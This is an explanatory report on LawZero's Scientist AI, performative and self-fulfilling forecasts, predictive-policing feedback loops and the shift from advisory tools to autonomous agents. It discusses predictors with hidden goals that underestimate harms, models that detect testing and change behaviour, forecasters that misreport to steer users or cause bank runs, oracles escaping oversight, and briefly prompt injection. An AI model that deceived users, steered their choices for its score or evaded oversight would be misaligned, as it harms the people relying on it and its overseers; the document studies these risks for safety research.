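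No computer could calculate the exact posterior for everything people might ask, so the network only approximates it. Its loss is zero if it matches the posterior on every question, and positive otherwise. Bengio and colleagues argue that with enough computing power, unjustified confidence should become very rare, such as giving a statement more than a 95% chance when the posterior gives it less than 90%. The proof is short because it assumes that the trained predictor gets close to the posterior on the questions people actually ask after its release, which is most of what one would want to know.

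### Training that ignores consequences

A good training target is not enough if the training process also rewards something else. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that earlier proposals for oracles assumed developers would reward the oracles for making good predictions in the future. Such an oracle could benefit from lying now to get more computing power, or from making the world much easier to predict by killing everyone.

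Consequence-invariant training is meant to remove this incentive. The training process must never reward, penalise or select a predictor for what its answers cause after release. Suppose the ministry trains five versions of the alert system, tries each in a different city for a year, and keeps the one with the fewest recorded errors. This would break the rule, because the winner might be the version whose scores best shaped what the police looked for and found. The ministry could instead compare the versions on records it collected before training. It could also use data from after the release in a later training run, but only as more evidence for the predictor to explain.

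Bengio also rules out imagined feedback, in which training rewards the model for the effects it expects its answers to have. The model can still learn to forecast the effects of its answers.

The 2026 paper gives a stricter version of the rule, based on symmetry. Roughly, if two futures are equally likely given the past, training should treat a predictor that favours one the same as a predictor that favours the other. Bengio and colleagues illustrate this with a number that moves one step left or right each turn, where forecasting a step to the right makes that step more likely. A predictor trying to bring the number to +10 would forecast right whenever the number was below 10 and left whenever it was above. A predictor with the required symmetry couldn't do this, because any pull towards +10 on one side of zero would come with an equal pull towards −10 on the other. It could still steer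 the number to zero, since zero is its own mirror image, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this gap.

They also say the strict version would be hard to verify from a system's behaviour. Institutions would find the simpler rule hard to follow. A government that bought several predictors would want to renew the contract for whichever had worked best in practice, and over the years that would select predictors by the consequences of their predictions.

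### Withholding risky answers

The last part of the design is a guardrail that can withhold an answer. Human designers first specify a harmful event *H*, such as the system escaping human oversight. Before releasing each answer, the system uses the predictor to estimate the probability of *H* with and without the release. The guardrail converts each probability *p* to log-odds, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), and withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of *H* by at least a threshold *α*.

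Suppose releasing an answer would raise the chance of *H* from one in a million to two in a million. The log-odds would rise by about 0.69, so a guardrail with a threshold of 0.5 would withhold the answer, even though the absolute risk would still be tiny.

Answers that each pass the guardrail could still add up to a serious risk. If 100 answers each raised the log-odds of harm by 0.05, and the effects added, the chance of harm would rise from one in a million to about one in 6,700. Bengio and colleagues therefore have to assume separately that an honest predictor behind the guardrail would stay within an overall limit, which they call A_safe.

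They also assume that withholding an answer is the cautious choice. This might not be true of the alert system, because people could die if it withheld a true warning of an attack. They say such cases need their own analysis.

### The bound on dangerous predictors

The same predictor both answers questions and judges whether its answers are safe, so to cause *H* it would have to underestimate the danger of its own answers. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of *H* by more than A_safe. They calculate this rise from the honest posterior, because nobody has access to the true probabilities. Their theorem is that, at every step of training,

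probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

R_shell and C_bad both refer to loss bands, which are groups of predictors with roughly the same loss. R_shell is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the networks' weights are random. C_bad is an upper limit on the factor by which training can increase the dangerous fraction within a band.

The proof assumes that such a limit exists. In each band, the dangerous fraction was at most R_shell before training, and training multiplies it by at most C_bad. The overall probability is an average over the bands, so it is at most C_bad × R_shell.

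To illustrate with invented numbers, if R_shell were one in a billion and C_bad were 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. If C_bad were a billion, the bound would be 1, which is uninformative because no probability can exceed 1.

To show why R_shell might be small, Bengio and colleagues consider harms that would take many coordinated errors. In their example, a mental-health chatbot gradually harms 100 users, and the guardrail would have to misjudge 100 crucial messages to each of them. If each misjudgement had a 1% chance and all were independent, the chance of all 10,000 happening would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They present this only as an illustration, and the theorem does not assume independence.

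The errors would probably be far from independent, because the same weights produce all of them. A network that had learned one false rule, such as that flattery never hurts anyone, could misjudge all 10,000 messages at once. If one in a million random networks in some loss band had such a flaw, and the flaw was enough to cause *H*, R_shell would be at least one in a million regardless of the number of messages. The paper's appendix includes the caveat that the argument weakens if dangerous errors lie in directions that barely affect the loss.

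Even a tiny R_shell would not be enough to ensure safety. Bengio illustrates the rarity of dangerous predictors with the board game Go. If only one move in 100 is good, random play has about a 10⁻²⁰⁰ chance of finding 100 good moves in a row. But Go programs routinely win, because their training rewards winning. The risk therefore also depends on C_bad, which captures whether training pushes a predictor towards danger as training pushes a Go program towards winning.

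Consequence-invariant training removes the direct pressure towards goals, but accidental pressure could remain, so inner optimisers are still a concern. If general-purpose planning helps a network predict, and networks that plan are more often dangerous, then training could favour dangerous predictors without ever rewarding harm. Bengio and colleagues reply that whether false safety reports come from an inner optimiser or from ordinary error, the predictor's answers would have to depart from the posterior in a coordinated way. The loss penalises those departures, provided training includes enough questions about safety. I think this is a good reply to the idea that planning ability alone makes a predictor dangerous. It is weaker against a network that gives accurate answers almost everywhere and false ones in a few decisive cases, because that network's loss would be almost as low as an honest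 predictor's.

Researchers cannot yet settle by measurement whether an AI trained only to predict can acquire goals of its own. Random networks almost never predict well, so nobody could generate enough accurate ones to count how many are dangerous. Bengio and colleagues say that neither R_shell nor C_bad can be computed directly in practice. They suggest deliberately searching for dangerous predictors within a narrow loss band. Finding many would refute the claim that R_shell is small, though finding none would not prove it. Another test would check whether signals available to the training program, such as the slope of the loss, can distinguish dangerous predictors from others with the same loss. If they can, C_bad might be large.

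### What the argument leaves out

The theorem covers only danger that arises from the predictor's own hidden goals. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) calls it a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee. The theorem doesn't cover misuse, such as a ministry using an honest predictor to find and arrest journalists, or honest mistakes caused by a lack of data or computing power. For example, if nothing in the alert system's data suggested that mass freezes could start a bank run, the honest posterior and the guardrail might both rate the freezes as safe.

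The theorem also does not cover prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that an AI reads. Contextualisation might help, since a message telling the system to ignore its rules would be converted into a record that somebody wrote it. But Bengio and colleagues leave this defence, and attacks on the software that does the converting, for future work. They also exclude agents built on top of the predictor and groups of interacting predictors.

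These exclusions matter for LawZero's claim that there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety. Bringing a predictor closer to the posterior may well make it less likely to deceive, but it would also make it more useful to a government trying to find its opponents.

### Can a predictor recommend building an agent?

*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, an essay on the 2025 design, objects that a predictor could be dangerous by giving good advice. Someone might ask how to cure cancer and be given steps that include building an AI agent to do it. Following those steps could cause harm even if the predictor had no goals.

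The guardrail would help somewhat, because it would estimate the harm from releasing the plan. It would work only if the predictor could foresee what the agent would do and the designers had included that kind of harm in *H*. If people built the agent anyway, the theorem would not cover that agent.

A predictor whose advice people follow is still different from an agent. An agent aiming at some outcome would change its answer if it expected people to respond differently. An honest predictor asked whether a bridge will hold gives the same answer whether the engineer plans to repair the bridge or blow it up. But a few lines of code that carried out whichever intervention the alert system scored highest would turn the system into an agent.

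Bengio told 80,000 Hours that LawZero plans to build agents by asking the predictor which actions would achieve a user's goal safely. A separately trained agent might learn to exploit the guardrail's mistakes, so he would use one network as both the agent and the guardrail, and train it to avoid actions when its estimates of their harm are uncertain. The theorem in the 2026 paper does not cover this plan.

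### Can it learn causes without acting?

The same essay argues that a system cannot identify causes by observation alone. Records of frozen accounts, for instance, do not by themselves show whether freezing them prevents crime. To find out, someone has to make causal assumptions or intervene. The essay concludes that a Scientist AI would fall behind AIs that can explore.

One commenter replied that some useful causal assumptions are easy to find, such as that causes usually come before their effects and people are usually right when they talk about causes. The essay's author answered that a system relying on these would be indexing existing knowledge instead of doing science.

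Bengio argues that the predictor can learn from other people's interventions. Its data would include what happened when people or AIs took particular actions. For example, someone who reads the results of a hospital's randomised trial can learn as much from them as the doctors who ran it. When no such record exists, the predictor can estimate which new experiment would most reduce its uncertainty, and people or a separate system can carry it out.

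This seems enough to show that a predictor could learn a great deal about causes without acting. It might learn more slowly than an AI that ran its own experiments, which would matter if companies were racing. The objection also matters for safety, because the guardrail has to estimate the effects of releasing an answer. The 2026 paper assumes that the data will eventually reveal as much about the world's causal structure as any observations could. Until then, the guardrail's estimates could be least reliable for actions nobody has tried.

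### What if it reasons about itself?

A system that predicts the world well will probably have to predict itself, since its own answers affect what happens. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* doubts that an AI could understand the world without modelling itself. Bengio and colleagues had suggested in 2025 that the system could make forecasts for an imaginary world in which it didn't exist or had no influence.

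The 2026 design no longer requires the predictor to be ignorant of its answers' effects. It treats each released answer as an action whose effects the predictor can forecast, which also lets the surrounding software handle predictions that change what they predict. Bengio and colleagues argue that knowing about these effects gives the predictor no reason to prefer any of them. They also require the predictor to keep no memory between questions, which would make it harder for the predictor to carry out a plan over many answers.

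Self-knowledge could nevertheless make coordination easier. A network that could tell it was no longer in training could follow a single rule, such as underestimating one kind of harm from then on, without remembering anything. There is some experimental evidence that ordinary language models have such abilities. Bengio and colleagues cite studies in which models detected that researchers were testing them and changed their behaviour, and one in which models recognised noise that researchers had added to their internal activity. These models were not Scientist AIs, and recognising a test is far from having a plan. But the results make it harder to assume that 10,000 false answers would each need a separate accident.

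### Experiments so far

The 2026 paper reports no results from a trained Scientist AI. Bengio described two kinds of experiment to 80,000 Hours. In the first, LawZero would train models with fewer than about 10 billion weights from scratch and compare their honesty and ability with those of ordinary models of the same size trained on the same data. In the second, it would continue training a larger existing language model with the new method and measure whether the model became less deceptive as training went on.

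The second approach is much cheaper and would produce a more capable system sooner, but it lacks the mathematical guarantee, which requires training from scratch. Bengio thinks the result would probably be safe anyway. LawZero had raised about $35 million from philanthropy at the time of the interview, and he estimated that a full-scale model trained from scratch would cost billions.

Bengio said that most of the openly available models LawZero tried in its early work did worse on standard benchmarks after a little further training on anything, probably because their developers had trained them too closely to the tests. If a model's scores fall after Scientist AI training, researchers will have to work out whether it has become less capable or has only lost the benefit of that test-specific training.

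## Can an AI make its predictions come true by announcing them?

Even a predictor with no hidden goals can change events, because people act on its forecasts. If the alert system announces that a bank will probably fail, depositors may rush to withdraw their savings and cause the failure. A forecaster aiming only for accuracy can therefore improve its score by making the world more predictable. Training on past data does not directly reward a model for doing this, but other kinds of training could. Even without any motive to influence events, a forecaster can corrupt the records that later forecasts depend on.

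### When a forecast changes the odds

A performative prediction is one that changes the probability of what it predicts. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, traces the name to the philosophy of language, where a performative utterance, such as "I promise", changes the world instead of describing it.

Let *f*(*p*) be the true chance of an event after someone announces a chance of *p*. The value of *f*(*p*) depends on *p* for a bank run, but not for tomorrow's weather. A fixed point is an announcement for which *f*(*p*) = *p*, so the forecast is accurate after people react to it.

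Sometimes there is no fixed point, meaning no forecast that stays accurate once it is announced. Suppose an attack on the port has an 80% chance of happening if the police stay away and a 10% chance if they go, and they go whenever the alert system announces 50% or more. Any announcement of 50% or more makes the true chance 10%, and any lower announcement makes it 80%, so no single number can be right. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) proposes making the forecast conditional on whatever links it to the outcome, which here is the police response. The system would report 80% without the police and 10% with them, and both numbers would be right.

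### The forecaster that prefers a bank run

If the true chance varies continuously with the announcement, there is always at least one fixed point, and there may be several. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper whose AI publishes the chance of a run on a bank. Readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money, and the true chance becomes

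*f*(*p*) = *p* − 1.5(*p* − 0.1)(*p* − 0.6)(*p* − 0.9).

The fixed points are 10%, 60% and 90%, because each makes one of the brackets zero. The AI could honestly announce any of the three forecasts, but they describe very different futures for the bank.

Suppose the newspaper rewards its AI with the logarithmic score, which is the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually happened. A perfect score is 0 and all others are negative. The expected score is *f* ln *p* + (1 − *f*) ln(1 − *p*), which gives these results:

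| Announced chance of a run | True chance after the announcement | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 5.5% | 8.6% | −0.301 |
| 10% | 10% | −0.325 |
| 60% | 60% | −0.673 |
| 90% | 90% | −0.325 |
| 97.3% | 93.7% | −0.252 |

Announcing about 97.3% earns the highest possible expected score. That forecast is slightly too high, since a run then happens 94% of the time. The bigger problem is that an AI choosing its announcements purely for their expected score would cause those runs when an honest forecast of 10% was available. The Brier score has the same problem. Under it, the best announcement is 100%, and a run follows about 95% of the time.

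The AI in this example would choose whichever future it could predict best. That future is a run, because the formula happens to make an extreme forecast of a run slightly more self-fulfilling than an extreme forecast of calm. If the middle fixed point were at 40% instead of 60%, the same AI would choose calm.

### No scoring rule fixes this in general

The logarithmic and Brier scores are both proper, so they reward honesty when forecasts don't affect events. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that no strictly proper scoring rule guarantees honesty when forecasts do affect events. Even if there is only one fixed point, meaning a forecast that is still accurate after people react to it, a different forecast can score better. If people's reactions vary smoothly with the forecast and are otherwise random, the best forecast short of certainty is almost never a fixed point.

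The error depends on how much influence the forecaster has. Suppose each percentage point added to the announcement raises the true chance by *α* points. Under the Brier score, if *α* is below one half and the best-scoring announcement is strictly between 0% and 100%, that announcement differs from the resulting true chance by *α* times the announcement's distance from 50%. For example, if *α* is 0.2 and the fixed point is 30%, the forecaster scores best by announcing 23.3%, which makes the true chance 28.7%.

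Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, found the same incentive to make extreme forecasts in a model of this kind. The paper also considered events that confident forecasts make less certain, as when voters stay at home because their candidate seems sure to win. The forecaster still did best by misreporting, but in the opposite direction. Fining the forecaster when an audit caught a misreport brought its best forecast closer to the truth but never made it fully honest, and Chan adds that it is unclear how to fine an algorithm.

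Oesterheld and colleagues found scoring rules for yes-or-no questions that make the error as small as one likes, but these rules are impractical. If announcements moved the true chance point for point, and the newspaper tolerated an error of one percentage point, accuracy on forecasts near 67% would have to count about 4,000 times as much as accuracy on forecasts near 50%. The forecaster would also still favour either the highest or the lowest fixed point, so it could report honestly and choose the bank run. For questions with three or more possible answers, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

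In 948 simulated cases with five possible outcomes, the average distance between the best-scoring forecast and the truth was 0.100, about the error from moving seven percentage points from one outcome to another. The forecast's average distance from the fixed point was 0.152, or about eleven points. The simulations used random linear reactions, so they indicate only that the errors need not be tiny. Nobody has measured *f* for a real national forecaster.

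### Steering a choice between two actions

Conditional forecasts solve the problem of the port, but they create another if someone uses them to choose an action. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) illustrates this with an example from Othman and Sandholm (2010). One action has a 50% chance of a good outcome, and another has a 25% chance. The user will take whichever action the forecaster rates higher, and the forecaster earns a logarithmic score only for its forecast about that action.

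Suppose a police chief must decide whether her officers should stand back from a march or seal off the square. The march has a 50% chance of ending peacefully if they stand back and a 25% chance if they seal the square. If the forecaster reports both chances honestly, she stands back, and its expected log score is ln 0.5, or −0.693. If it claims that standing back has only a 20% chance, she seals the square, and its expected score rises to −0.562, because an outcome with a 25% chance is easier to predict than one with an even chance. The march is then half as likely to end peacefully, and nobody can check the false forecast, because the police never stood back.

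### When would a real system have this incentive?

These results concern a forecaster that picks whichever report has the highest expected score. Ordinary training on past data does not directly reward a model for doing that, because the bank in the training data failed or survived years ago and the model's output cannot change what happened. LawZero's consequence-invariant training is meant to ensure that the model is still not rewarded for doing so after release.

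Hudson lists several ways the incentive could still arise. A model might search through possible predictions and choose by expected score. Competition between companies might favour predictors whose forecasts came true, for whatever reason. Or a model trained on past data might learn to aim for a good score, which looks the same as reporting the truth until its forecasts start to affect people.

The essay *Predictors as Agents* originally argued that the incentive would arise from ordinary training on a live stream of data. Its example was a predictor that watches an AI laboratory through a camera while the researchers consult its forecasts. Several different forecasts might each come true if the predictor announced them, and it would supposedly learn to announce the one that earned it the best score.

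The essay's claim was later retracted. Suppose the predictor forecasts future A 70% of the time and future B 30%, and each forecast comes true. The new data will then contain A 70% of the time, so training teaches the predictor to keep forecasting A 70% of the time. If B is easier to predict, the predictor gets better at the details of B but does not forecast it more often. The forecasts may drift towards simpler futures, but the predictor is not choosing futures to raise its score.

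The retraction seems right for training that only matches forecasts to whatever happened. Oesterheld and colleagues reach a similar result for a forecaster that repeatedly adjusts to the latest true chance. In the bank example, a forecaster that started at 50% would see a true chance of 47.6%, lower its forecast, and end up at 10%. One that started at 70% would end up at 90%. The bank's fate depends on the starting forecast, but the forecaster isn't trying to bring about either outcome.

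A very capable model might infer that self-fulfilling predictions exist even if it never encountered one in training. It would also need a reason to use them. It is unsettled whether training on prediction alone could produce an inner goal that gives it such a reason.

Reinforcement learning, which researchers now use to train forecasting models, is a more direct concern because it rewards a model for the score itself. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) describes a model trained on 100,000 questions. It reached a Brier score of 0.190 on 1,265 questions from the prediction market Polymarket when seven of its answers were combined. *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future* (2025) reports gains from letting a model generate its own reasoning and learn from how events turned out. A model cannot influence answers that are already known, such as those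 in a stored set of past questions.

*FutureWorld* (2026) goes further by training agents on questions that are still open. The agents search for evidence, make a forecast, and receive a reward once the outcome is known. Their forecasts improved over eight consecutive days of training. If people had been acting on those forecasts, the agents would also have earned rewards for any that came true as a result.

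The training method, GRPO, would probably cancel much of this incentive. It compares several forecasts on the same question and reinforces those that did better than the others. All of them are scored against the same outcome, so an outcome that is easier to predict raises every score and gives little advantage to the forecast that caused it. A company that instead rewarded a forecaster for its total accuracy over a year would lose this protection.

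Learning to steer events by trial and error would also be slow. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu et al., 2026) notes that rewards from real outcomes are rare and delayed, and give a model little information about which of its steps helped. A model's scores could improve because it foresaw events or because it influenced them, so developers would have to test for influence separately.

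Models learn to steer users' choices with their forecasts when training clearly rewards it. Hudson built a small simulated world with eight actions and eight outcomes, and trained models in a way that took into account how their forecasts affected the user's choice. The models became more accurate about the actions the user took and less accurate about actions in general, while the user's benefit stopped rising. This shows the incentive works as the theory predicts, though Hudson deliberately built it into the training.

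### Police software and its own records

A forecast can be self-fulfilling even if the system that makes it has no incentive to influence the outcome. The best-studied case is predictive policing, in which software uses crime records to recommend where officers should patrol. Officers then find crimes where the software sent them, and those crimes enter the records used for the next forecast.

Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, tested an algorithm published by the company PredPol on drug crime in Oakland, California. Health surveys suggested that drug use was spread fairly evenly across the city, but two mostly poor and non-white areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as other areas. Under the algorithm, police would have targeted black residents at about twice the rate of white residents. Lum and Isaac then simulated a year of policing, assuming that extra patrols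 would uncover 20% more crime in the places they visited. Over that year, the algorithm predicted with increasing confidence that most of the crime was in those places.

This was a simulation using old police records, and The Markup (2021) points out that it did not involve predictions PredPol had actually issued. Independent studies were rare because the companies had not released their raw data.

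Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, explain the loop with an urn. A city has one officer and two neighbourhoods, A and B. The urn holds red balls for crimes on record in A and black balls for crimes on record in B. Each day goes as follows:

1. The police draw a ball at random, note its colour and put it back.
2. The officer patrols the neighbourhood of that colour.
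3. If she finds a crime, the police add another ball of the same colour. If she doesn't, the urn stays as it was.

The more red balls there are, the more often she goes to A, and the more chances she has to add red balls. Suppose crime is equally common in both neighbourhoods and the urn starts with one ball of each colour. The long-run share of patrols in A could then be anything from 0% to 100%, with every value equally likely, and the police would never find out that the neighbourhoods had equal crime.

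If crime rates differ even slightly, the urn does worse. If each visit has a 10% chance of finding a crime in A and an 11% chance in B, the share of patrols going to B approaches 100%. Simulations with Oakland data gave the same result. When the two busiest neighbourhoods were paired, the busier one should have received 56.7% of patrols but ended up with all of them.

Residents also report crimes, including where no officer is present, which weakens the loop. If reports and discoveries count equally, Ensign and colleagues' formula gives the busiest neighbourhood about 60% of patrols instead of 56.7%. This distortion is much smaller than the total takeover, but the result assumes that residents report crime at the same rate everywhere. Drug use and payments to extremists have few witnesses who would call the police, so a system used to detect them would depend mostly on its own discoveries.

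The loop also has a fairly simple remedy. If police spend 90% of their time in A, they can discard 90% of their crime records from A and 10% of those from B. The remaining records then reflect the true crime rates. In simulations of PredPol over a year, this filter brought patrols close to the correct shares, though the results were quite noisy. Ensign and colleagues caution that it may fail if the rates at which police discover crime do not match the true rates.

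The alert system would need a similar correction. Investigators would find most fraud among the people it flagged, and might take that as proof that it had flagged the right people. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) cites earlier work showing that a model's false positive rate rises when people rely on it too heavily and it later trains on cases it has already classified.

### Errors that look like successes

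Engineers normally discover that a predictor is faulty when its forecasts turn out wrong. Self-fulfilling forecasts remove this warning. King and Mertens call the result "errors without error signals" in *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction*.

In one thought experiment, police captains receive daily forecasts of crime hotspots, but a software bug makes the hotspots effectively random. One captain uses the software as intended and sends extra officers to the hotspots. The officers record extra crime there, so the forecasts appear accurate and the captain has no reason to doubt them. Another captain only rotates which officers go where, without changing the number in any area. She finds no more crime in the hotspots than elsewhere and realises that something is wrong. A third sends officers away from the hotspots, and the forecasts fail, which also alerts her to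 a problem.

Her trust in the forecasts will probably grow, which King and Mertens call a credibility feedback loop. This can happen even if the software never learns from the new records. If the software does learn from them, its forecasts also change, as in the urn.

Doctors may withdraw life support from a coma patient because a test predicts a poor outcome. The patient then dies, so nobody can find out whether the test was wrong. The doctors may have acted reasonably, but even a hundred such deaths would provide no evidence about whether the test works.

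Checking more of the same people may not help. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) consider forecasts that affect both a sample and the wider population. In the worst case, the sample fulfils the forecasts while the population does the opposite. They also find a trade-off between changing the world and learning from it. A ministry that acts on every alert will learn very little about what would have happened if it hadn't.

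The ministry can reveal the problem with a controlled trial, in which it withholds a random share of alerts from officials and compares what happens in those cases with what happens in the rest. This works well for suspected fraud, but few ministers would agree to it for suspected bombings, because officials would have to do nothing about some alerts that might be true.

### Hiding some of the answers

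Stuart Armstrong proposed using hidden forecasts to train the predictor as well as to test it. As Rubi and Johannes describe it in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, the operators randomly choose a small share of forecasts, hide each one until the event is over, and train the predictor only on those. It learns to predict what would happen if nobody saw its forecast, and it has no incentive to influence anyone. Researchers call such a predictor a counterfactual oracle.

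The method removes a motive, but people still react to the forecasts they do see. If a run has a 65% chance of happening with the forecast hidden, publishing that figure raises the chance to about 66%. If the newspaper updates the figure whenever the odds change, the chance climbs to 90%.

Hiding an answer can also fail to keep its content secret. Someone who wants to know about the bank will probably ask again in different words and see that answer. Two companies might each hide their own oracle's forecast while publishing forecasts of the same event on other days. Each oracle would then predict a world that reacts to the other's forecasts, and their forecasts could converge on a self-fulfilling one. Rubi and Johannes conclude that avoiding this would require the oracles to predict a world where no oracles can exist, and they do not know how to train for that.

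### Making predictors compete

To solve the police chief's problem, Hudson proposes asking two predictors and giving each its own accuracy score minus the other's. If both honestly give a 50% chance of peace when the police stand back, each gets zero. If both falsely say 20%, the chief seals the square and each still gets zero. Sealing the square makes the outcome easier to predict, but this helps both predictors equally, so neither gains from it.

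Either predictor could score better by telling the truth. Suppose the chief believes the more favourable forecast for each action. If one predictor changes its answer to an honest 50%, she stands back, and that predictor expects to gain 0.223 from the liar. Hudson proves that this kind of competition leads the user to the best action, and that no other symmetric scoring rule can guarantee this. In the small simulated world, the competition prevented models from learning to steer and reduced steering in models that had already learned it.

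This remedy is probably the most promising one for giving advice about decisions, because the user doesn't have to ignore any forecasts. However, the theorems assume that both predictors know the true probabilities, and two predictors that shared some other goal could coordinate their lies without lowering their scores. The user also has to describe the actions in enough detail. In Hudson's example, a professor asks which restaurant to choose but not which dish, so a predictor could still influence what she orders. Searching through a million more detailed options would take only about 20 rounds of comparison.

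### Treating the announcement as an action

Even with competing predictors, the newspaper's editors must still decide what to print about the bank. They could treat publishing as an action with its own consequences and ask for the chance of a run if they print 10%, if they print 90%, and if they print nothing. People would then choose what to publish. Here the choice is easy, because 10% is accurate once printed and keeps the bank open. LawZero's design treats the predictor's answers in much the same way.

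Many cases would be harder. If the only fixed point were 90%, the editors could save the bank only by staying silent or by publishing a number they knew to be false. A government in that position would often be tempted to publish the false number. The method also needs good estimates of how people will react, and these are scarce for announcements nobody has made before. *Actions Have Consequences* proposes intervention testing to detect whether predictions affect outcomes. Such tests would be a sensible first step before a ministry published any forecast widely.

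### From distortion to catastrophe

A distorted forecast about one bank or neighbourhood is a local problem. How far it spreads depends first on the strength of the feedback. Suppose each percentage point added to the announced forecast raises the true chance by *α* points, and the forecaster keeps updating. A false rumour that initially adds 2 points to the forecast then ends up adding 2 / (1 − *α*), which is 4 points when *α* is 0.5 and 20 points when *α* is 0.9. When *α* is 1 or more, the forecast can keep rising until something else stops it, as the bank forecast does once it passes 60%.

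A forecaster that everybody trusts would have a higher *α* than one among many, and it would affect every bank at once. Depositors who read different newspapers make different mistakes, and some leave their money in the bank. If they all follow one system, they may all withdraw their money on the same morning. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes how firms with enough of this influence, which researchers call performative power, can steer whole populations towards profitable outcomes.

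Rubi and Johannes share Bengio's more extreme worry, that an oracle optimizing for accuracy might kill everyone to make the world predictable. This would take much more than the incentive in the bank example, because an oracle that optimizes only its score on the current question has no incentive to make later questions easier. It would have to optimize its scores over many questions, plan across them, and find forecasts that would lead people to destroy themselves. No experiment so far has shown anything close to this.

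A catastrophe that nobody intended seems more plausible, but it would require people to act on forecasts faster than they could check them, with results they could not undo. Predictive policing did not meet those conditions. *Five Ethical Challenges Facing Data-Driven Policing* recounts that Los Angeles stopped using PredPol in 2020 after years of criticism, and that Santa Cruz and Oakland banned predictive policing soon afterwards. Critics in those cities had other sources of data, and police could redirect a mistaken patrol the next day. If one national system directed every police force and bank, critics would have no unaffected city for comparison. If the system also acted on its own forecasts automatically, people might not have time to check them first.

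## Why would a system that watches and predicts be given power to act?

Critics of predictive policing had time to find its mistakes partly because officers still decided what to do with each forecast. The time people would have to find a more powerful predictor's mistakes depends on how much they let it do by itself. Writers on AI have argued since 2012 about whether people would keep such systems only as advisers. Since then, many organisations have, for ordinary reasons such as speed and cost, let software act, and several governments have badly harmed their own citizens by doing so.

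### Advisers or agents?

Holden Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, proposed that very capable AI should work like Google Maps, which scores many routes and displays the best one, leaving the driver free to ignore it. Karnofsky called this kind of software a tool. A tool and an agent both calculate which action would most increase some measure, such as the number of attacks prevented. The tool then shows a person that action and its likely consequences, while the agent carries it out. Nearly all software at the time could run as a tool, so Karnofsky expected advanced AI to do so too, and thought this far safer than trying to give an agent the right goals.

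Turning a tool into an agent can be easy because only the last step differs. Karnofsky accepted that people might build agents to get ahead of their rivals, but said that security measures should stop them. He also suggested that developers could let a tool collect data more freely by dropping particular human reviews once the process had proved reliable. This is sensible for data collection, but a ministry could use the same reasoning to let the alert system freeze accounts, and could cite a good record each time it dropped a check.

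Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute Karnofsky was criticising, replied that tool AI was neither simple to build nor the obvious way for AI to develop, as *Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?* summarises. One difficulty is that people often can't check advanced advice. If a tool recommends a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, doctors may have to trust its prediction of how the protein will fold. He also pointed out that a lot of software already acts without human approval: cars adjust their own fuel mix, and trading programs place their own orders.

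In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern argued that agents would outcompete tools because people want results more than advice. A driver, for example, would rather be taken to her destination than given good directions to it. Gwern also expected agents to become more intelligent than tools, because agents can choose which data to gather and which experiments to run. This second claim is more doubtful, because modern language models get most of their ability from learning to predict a fixed body of text, and developers add the ability to act with comparatively little further training. A tool could therefore be very intelligent, but people might still prefer an agent.

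### How far agents had spread by 2026

The economic part of Gwern's prediction has held up well. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 prominent agents and found that developers had released 24 of them, or given them major new abilities to act, in 2024 and 2025. The ones most like a monitoring system are business agents that wait for an event, such as a new email or a change in a database, and then respond. Six of the 30 can do this without human involvement. For four of the 30, the index found no documented way to stop the agent while it was running, although an undocumented way may exist.

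The index covers only agents, so it can't show how common they are. In the McKinsey survey reported in *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), 40% of respondents from large organisations said their organisation was scaling up agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The figure for smaller organisations stayed at 22%. Use within any one part of a business was much lower. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* puts it at 12% for IT departments and 3% for manufacturing.

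People also supervise agents less closely as they get used to them. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users of its coding agent let it work without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, and that users did so in over 40% of sessions by the time they had completed 750. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, which Anthropic interprets as a shift from approving every step to watching for trouble.

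On Anthropic's wider service, 73% of agents' actions appeared to have a human involved in some way, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. These figures are estimates by Anthropic's own model. Human involvement was less common in the most complex tasks (67%) than in the simplest (87%).

Agents have spread quickly, but most organisations still use them sparingly, and people oversee most of what they do. Nearly half of the recorded actions were in software engineering, where people can often undo a mistake. If the alert system froze a family's account on the day their rent was due, the harm would be harder to undo.

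### Why people stop checking

The simplest reason to let such a system act is to save time, and this can happen without anyone deciding that machines should rule. ICWA describes cameras that flag a person lingering outside a jeweller's and alert a nearby patrol within seconds, before any crime. Gwern explains the pressure for speed with Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that speeding up one step of a process helps less and less as the other steps come to take up most of the time. If a person accounts for half the time a trading decision takes, improving the software can at most double the speed of trading.

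Suppose the alert system scores a bank transfer in one second, and an officer needs five minutes to approve a freeze. A faster computer could save at most one second, but removing the officer would make the process about 300 times faster. If thieves can move the money abroad within ten seconds, the officer's approval would come too late. But the same speed makes mistakes harder to stop. In 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $400 million in about 45 minutes.

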